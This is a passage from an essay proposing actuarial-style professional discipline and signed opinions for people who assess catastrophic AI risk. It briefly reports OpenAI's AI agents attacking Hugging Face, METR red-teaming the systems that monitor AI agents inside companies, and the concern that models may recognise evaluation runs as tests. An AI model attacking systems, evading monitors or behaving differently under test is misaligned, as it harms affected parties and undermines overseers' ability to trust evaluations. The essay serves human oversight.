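It does weaken the idea that a high mark is enough to show good judgment. Most boards presumably wouldn't let a model decide whether to release a dangerous product just because it had scored 95% on a risk exam. If they would trust a person with the same score, it must be partly for other reasons, such as the person's experience or a professional body's power to discipline them. The exam also has to be supervised. A take-home assignment, such as the one actuarial candidates complete on the way to Associateship, may now show only that the candidate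 has access to a good model.

Examiners could instead test how well people check an AI system's work. Anthropic's risk report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A candidate could receive a similar review in which the examiner had planted errors, such as a wrong denominator or a safeguard that didn't cover every user. The marker would then know which errors the candidate should find. A good candidate would also point out that the model was reviewing an assessment of whether models like it could be trusted.

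## What would professional discipline for AI risk judgment need?

No professional body can yet stop a careless person from assessing catastrophic AI risk. GARP could withdraw someone's Risk and AI certificate, but nobody needs one to do the work. Five things together give actuarial discipline its force, and AI has early versions of some of them:

| Source of force | US actuaries | Catastrophic AI risk |
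|---|---|---|
| A reserved role | Property insurers must name a qualified actuary to give an opinion on reserves | None, though Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 |
| Written standards | Binding standards of practice | No agreed standard for judging the risk |
| A duty to report | Members must report a colleague's unresolved material violation | California protects some employees who report, but doesn't oblige them to |
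| Investigators with access | The ABCD can interview people and collect documents | Outside assessors work inside two companies, on terms those companies agreed to |
| A career to lose | Expulsion ends the right to sign opinions | An employer can dismiss someone, but no professional body can bar them |

### Qualifications and standards

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of the largest AI developers. That creates work that a profession could eventually reserve for its members. But an auditor can be independent without being competent, and no recognised qualification for auditing frontier AI exists yet. Until one does, a developer can look for an undemanding auditor.

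The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to defining competence. It suggests that people who evaluate the riskiest models should have a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, have designed a published or widely used evaluation method, or have worked for three years in a relevant field. Outside evaluators also need good information security. A developer may go without outside evaluators if it searched early enough and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. These are sensible hiring criteria, but they give nobody a way to discipline an evaluator, since a university won't revoke a doctorate for a careless test its holder ran later.

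The British government planned for a profession more directly in a 2025 roadmap. It proposed bringing organisations together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems. Certification or registration of individuals would come later. That order seems right, because a professional body can punish dishonesty long before it can define a good estimate. But the plan covers AI assurance in general, and someone who checks recruitment software needs different knowledge from someone who judges whether a model could evade human control.

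Standards are the largest gap. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. OpenAI made a similar statement to NPR. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that evaluators can use to document the conditions they worked under. It is useful for judging an evaluator's independence, but an actuarial standard also governs how the actuary does the analysis.

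Writing that second kind of standard may be premature. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies' safety claims are also too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than check a company's claims. A disciplinary body could still enforce duties that don't depend on settled science, such as recording which tests failed and disclosing who paid for the work.

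### Who has to speak up?

California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to fix the problem. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about the reports at least quarterly.

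The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem may therefore have to rely on general employment law. Outside assessors aren't the developer's employees, so they don't seem to be covered either.

Actuaries are required to report, not just permitted to. An actuary can therefore tell an angry manager "my profession requires this", though many apparently ignore the duty. For AI, a duty to report would probably work best if it applied to the person who signs an opinion, because it would be easy to show later that this person had stayed silent. A duty on every researcher would be hard to enforce and might produce more reports than anyone could read.

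### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic began giving staff from METR access like that of its own employees in October 2026. It set out two conditions for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, and independence, which rules out owning equity in the company. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ a good deal:

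| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
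| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls within agreed categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |

The METR column follows EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and the Apollo column follows the company statements that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The last column comes from *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, in which Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

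Inside access can reveal problems that outsiders would miss. In two exercises earlier in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents within the company and found new vulnerabilities both times.

Critics think OpenAI's terms are too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an employee who wants to report a manager may not want the company to know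 about the conversation.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from rumors, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact, although Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI did so.

These assessors can investigate a company's models and practices, but they have no power over any individual's right to work. They are closer to the outside reviewer who examines an actuary's calculations than to the ABCD. A disciplinary body would need its own access, even when the company objected. Insurance regulators have such access by law. METR and Transluce get access by agreement, and Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material.

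### What would expulsion cost?

Actuaries fear expulsion because employers and regulators take it seriously, but an AI researcher expelled from a voluntary society could keep the same job.

Pay makes the problem worse. Suppose an expert at an AI company would lose $3 million in future earnings if a professional body barred them, and thinks a careless opinion has a 5% chance of leading to that. The expected loss is $150,000. If the expert also owns shares that would gain $1 million from a prompt release, discipline alone is a weak reason to be careful. Anthropic's rule against evaluators owning equity would remove that gain. The same rule should apply to anyone who signs an opinion on the company's behalf, although it might make it hard to recruit from companies that pay largely in shares.

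A signing expert also needs protection from the employer. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. NPR reports that the three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. An insurer that replaces its appointed actuary must tell its regulator about disagreements with that actuary. Whatever the reasons for the OpenAI dismissals, AI developers don't appear to have a similar duty.

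### A signed opinion on catastrophic risk

The statement of actuarial opinion can serve as a template for AI, with some important changes. An AI developer's board would name an "appointed assessor" to sign an opinion before each major release and before extensive use of a new model inside the company. An outside reviewer would then sign a separate statement on the quality of the assessor's work, a check that Equitable Life's reserves didn't have. The assessor should belong to the company because outside evaluators don't relieve a developer of responsibility for its models, as Anthropic accepts in its announcement about Accenture.

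The opinion would need to contain:

- **Scope.** The models, uses and safeguards it covers, the harms it considers, and any it leaves out.
- **The limit.** The highest annual probability of catastrophe that the company may accept. The assessor doesn't choose this. Since most of the people at risk are outsiders, lawmakers should probably set a ceiling, and the board could choose a stricter figure.
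- **The estimate.** A range, with the main assumptions behind it and the evidence for each.
- **Reliance.** Facts that the assessor accepted on someone else's word, and anything they asked for and didn't get.
- **Dissent.** The reasons of any qualified colleague who disagrees.
- **Expiry.** A date, and the events that would end the opinion sooner, such as a more capable model or the removal of a safeguard.

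The assessor would then choose one of four conclusions: the risk is within the limit, it is within the limit except for stated matters, it exceeds the limit, or there isn't enough evidence to form an opinion.

Copying the actuarial rule would be a mistake. An actuary can call an insurer's reserves reasonable if they fall anywhere within the range of reasonable estimates. Suppose an AI company's catastrophic risk is limited to 1 in 10,000 a year, and reasonable estimates of that risk run from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000. The company would pass under the actuarial rule because some reasonable estimates are below the limit. It would still pass if it were ten times as dangerous, with estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200. Companies would also pass more easily when experts knew less, because the range of reasonable estimates would be wider.

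For AI, the whole range should have to fall below the limit. The company in the example would then fail until it reduced the risk or produced better evidence, so it would have a reason to pay for that evidence. Under this rule, few honest assessors could sign a favourable opinion today. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report would fit the third conclusion better than the first, since METR agreed that the risk was low but had serious reservations about the evidence. A board that received a qualified opinion could still release the model if the law allowed it, but the directors would have to record why.

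At first, the standard behind the opinion would cover only how the assessor did the work. It could require a written threat model, a search for failures that the company's own tests would miss, and records good enough for another specialist to repeat the reasoning. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out at an October conference that inconsistent evaluation methods produce results that are hard to compare. EconoTimes also reports that evaluators may miss a danger if they test a model without the software that lets it act as an agent, because better software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An opinion should therefore cover the complete system that people will use.

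The full opinion would go to the board and a regulator, and the public would get a redacted version. Part of this already exists at OpenAI. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can complain directly to the committee about access. The published terms don't mention a regulator. If the committee disagreed with the rest of the board, people outside OpenAI might not find out.

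### What a director needs to know

The assessor reports how large the risk is and how good the evidence is. Directors have to decide whether to accept the risk, and they are also best placed to find out whether managers put pressure on the assessor. They need to understand test results but don't have to build the tests themselves.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) is a good starting point. When the company calls a model safer than the one before, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. A director can therefore ask who built them and whether the company trained the model on anything similar. Directors should also know whether a test measured what a model can do or what it tends to do. A model that can write malicious code but almost always refuses would look dangerous in a test of what it can do and safe in a test of what it tends to do.

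Some arithmetic also helps. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs designed to elicit bad behaviour. If the runs are independent, the true rate of bad behaviour could still be about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. At that rate, if the company's agents meet ten million similar situations a day, they would take about 30,000 bad actions daily. The director doesn't need to derive the 0.3%, but should know to ask for that figure and whether the model could have recognised the runs as tests.

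Other questions need no mathematics:

- What result would have made you refuse to sign?
- Which assumption would change your conclusion if it were wrong?
- What did you ask to see and not get?
- Who here disagrees with you, and may we speak to them alone?
- What could happen before our next meeting that would make this opinion out of date?

At Equitable, asking the question about dissent might have alerted the outside directors to Andrew Soundy's objections to the bonus policy. An assessor who can't name a result that would have changed the conclusion has probably written a justification for a decision someone had already made.

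A short course could teach all this, and an examiner could test it with a sample opinion that contains planted weaknesses. Requiring at least two directors to pass would be reasonable. Requiring every director to become an AI specialist would exclude people who are good at questioning managers. In most of the bank studies, banks with more financial experts on the board also didn't have smaller losses.

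### If the harm is irreversible

Disciplining someone for a mistake that could kill millions of people may seem pointless. Expelling the person who signed the opinion would console nobody, and the professional body might no longer exist to do it.

Like the actuarial bodies, an AI body could discipline its members for bad work, such as omitting a threat model or concealing a test result, whether or not a disaster follows.

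Discipline works only if someone reviews the opinions. Relying mainly on complaints, as the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD) does, would be far too passive here, and the field is small enough to do better. If five developers each filed four opinions a year, reviewers could examine all 20.

Investigations would also have to be quick. At the recent rate of progress, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would nearly triple during a six-month investigation. The disciplinary body would need the power to suspend an opinion while it investigates, so that the company couldn't keep relying on that opinion. Even then, discipline wouldn't protect against a careful opinion that was wrong, because a reviewer could approve it.

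### A small field with close ties

Most people who understand these risks have worked for AI developers, know people who do, or depend on the developers for access. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

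METR has been open about how depending on the companies it assesses affects its work. In its assessment of four companies in early 2026, it let any of them withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Each choice is understandable for an assessor that needs a company's goodwill to be allowed back, but bank examiners don't work under that constraint.

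Financial ties create other conflicts of interest. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of its assessors. Goodfire turned the idea down. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs and equipment.

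Despite the ties, METR publicly called Anthropic's case against misalignment far from adequate. That reflects well on METR, but a system shouldn't depend on one organisation's character. Pooled funding would help most if a regulator also assigned assessors to companies, because an assessor who annoyed one developer would still have work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods, which a professional code could extend to the whole field.

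Barring assessors who have ever worked for, befriended or shared an office with developers would shrink an already small pool, and might leave too few people to do the work. It seems better to forbid equity and recent employment, require disclosure of other ties, and recruit some assessors from other fields. A nuclear safety engineer or an actuary would need help with the models, but could recognise an unsupported assumption and would probably have fewer ties to the developer.

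### Secrecy

An investigator can't judge an opinion without seeing the evidence behind it, and AI companies have reasons to withhold some of that evidence. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's November assessment were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. Safety evidence can also help someone build a weapon.

An investigation is possible despite secrecy, because investigators can see material that the public can't. The ABCD works largely in private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

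However, a body that held every developer's secrets would attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through a page it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Investigators could reduce this risk by reading documents on each developer's premises and taking away only their conclusions.

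Confidentiality also keeps people from filing complaints, as the ABCD's chair has warned about actuaries. An AI code should therefore forbid assessors from signing any contract that doesn't allow disclosure to the disciplinary body.

When investigations are private, the public can't judge the investigators. Cotra proposes publishing as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. When some evidence must stay secret, the next best option is to state clearly what is missing. For its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In an earlier review, METR (2026) also assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and said whether it agreed with the stated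 reasons. A signed opinion could routinely include both an account of what is missing and an assessment of the redactions.

### False comfort and a single school of thought

A certificate might persuade a board to take a risk it would otherwise have refused, as Taleb said of VaR, and directors could later use the signed opinion to deflect blame.

The opinion can be written to make this use harder. It would give a range, list what the assessor couldn't establish, and expire within months. The law could also provide that the opinion isn't a complete defence, so that a director who ignored a clearly stated reservation would remain liable. These measures wouldn't stop a busy board from reading only the conclusion, which is one reason to require some directors to pass an exam on what the rest of such an opinion covers.

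Entrenchment is harder to prevent. The few organisations that know how to assess these risks would probably write the standards, set the exam and sit on the tribunal. Their members might all confidently make the same assumption, as British actuaries once did when they valued guarantees at a single interest rate. Someone who thought the whole approach misguided could fail the exam for saying so, even if they were right, or could leave the field.

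Several rules would make that less likely. Standards could lapse every two years unless the body renewed them. The outside reviewer could come from an organisation that uses different methods from the assessor's. Examiners could grade only the argument, not the estimate. Governments could wait to reserve the role by law until several bodies could train people for it, although that would leave discipline weak in the meantime.

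The body could also collect evidence about whether its favoured methods work. For example, it could require each opinion to include ten predictions that events would settle within six months, such as how the next model will score on a test or whether attackers will find a way around a safeguard. An assessor who signed four opinions a year would make 40 predictions. A well-calibrated assessor who gave each one a 90% chance would expect about 36 to come true, and the chance of 28 or fewer doing so would be less than 1 in 2,000 if the predictions were independent. This would expose overconfidence within a year, in dissenters and members of the dominant school alike, though it wouldn't show who is right about the probability of catastrophe.
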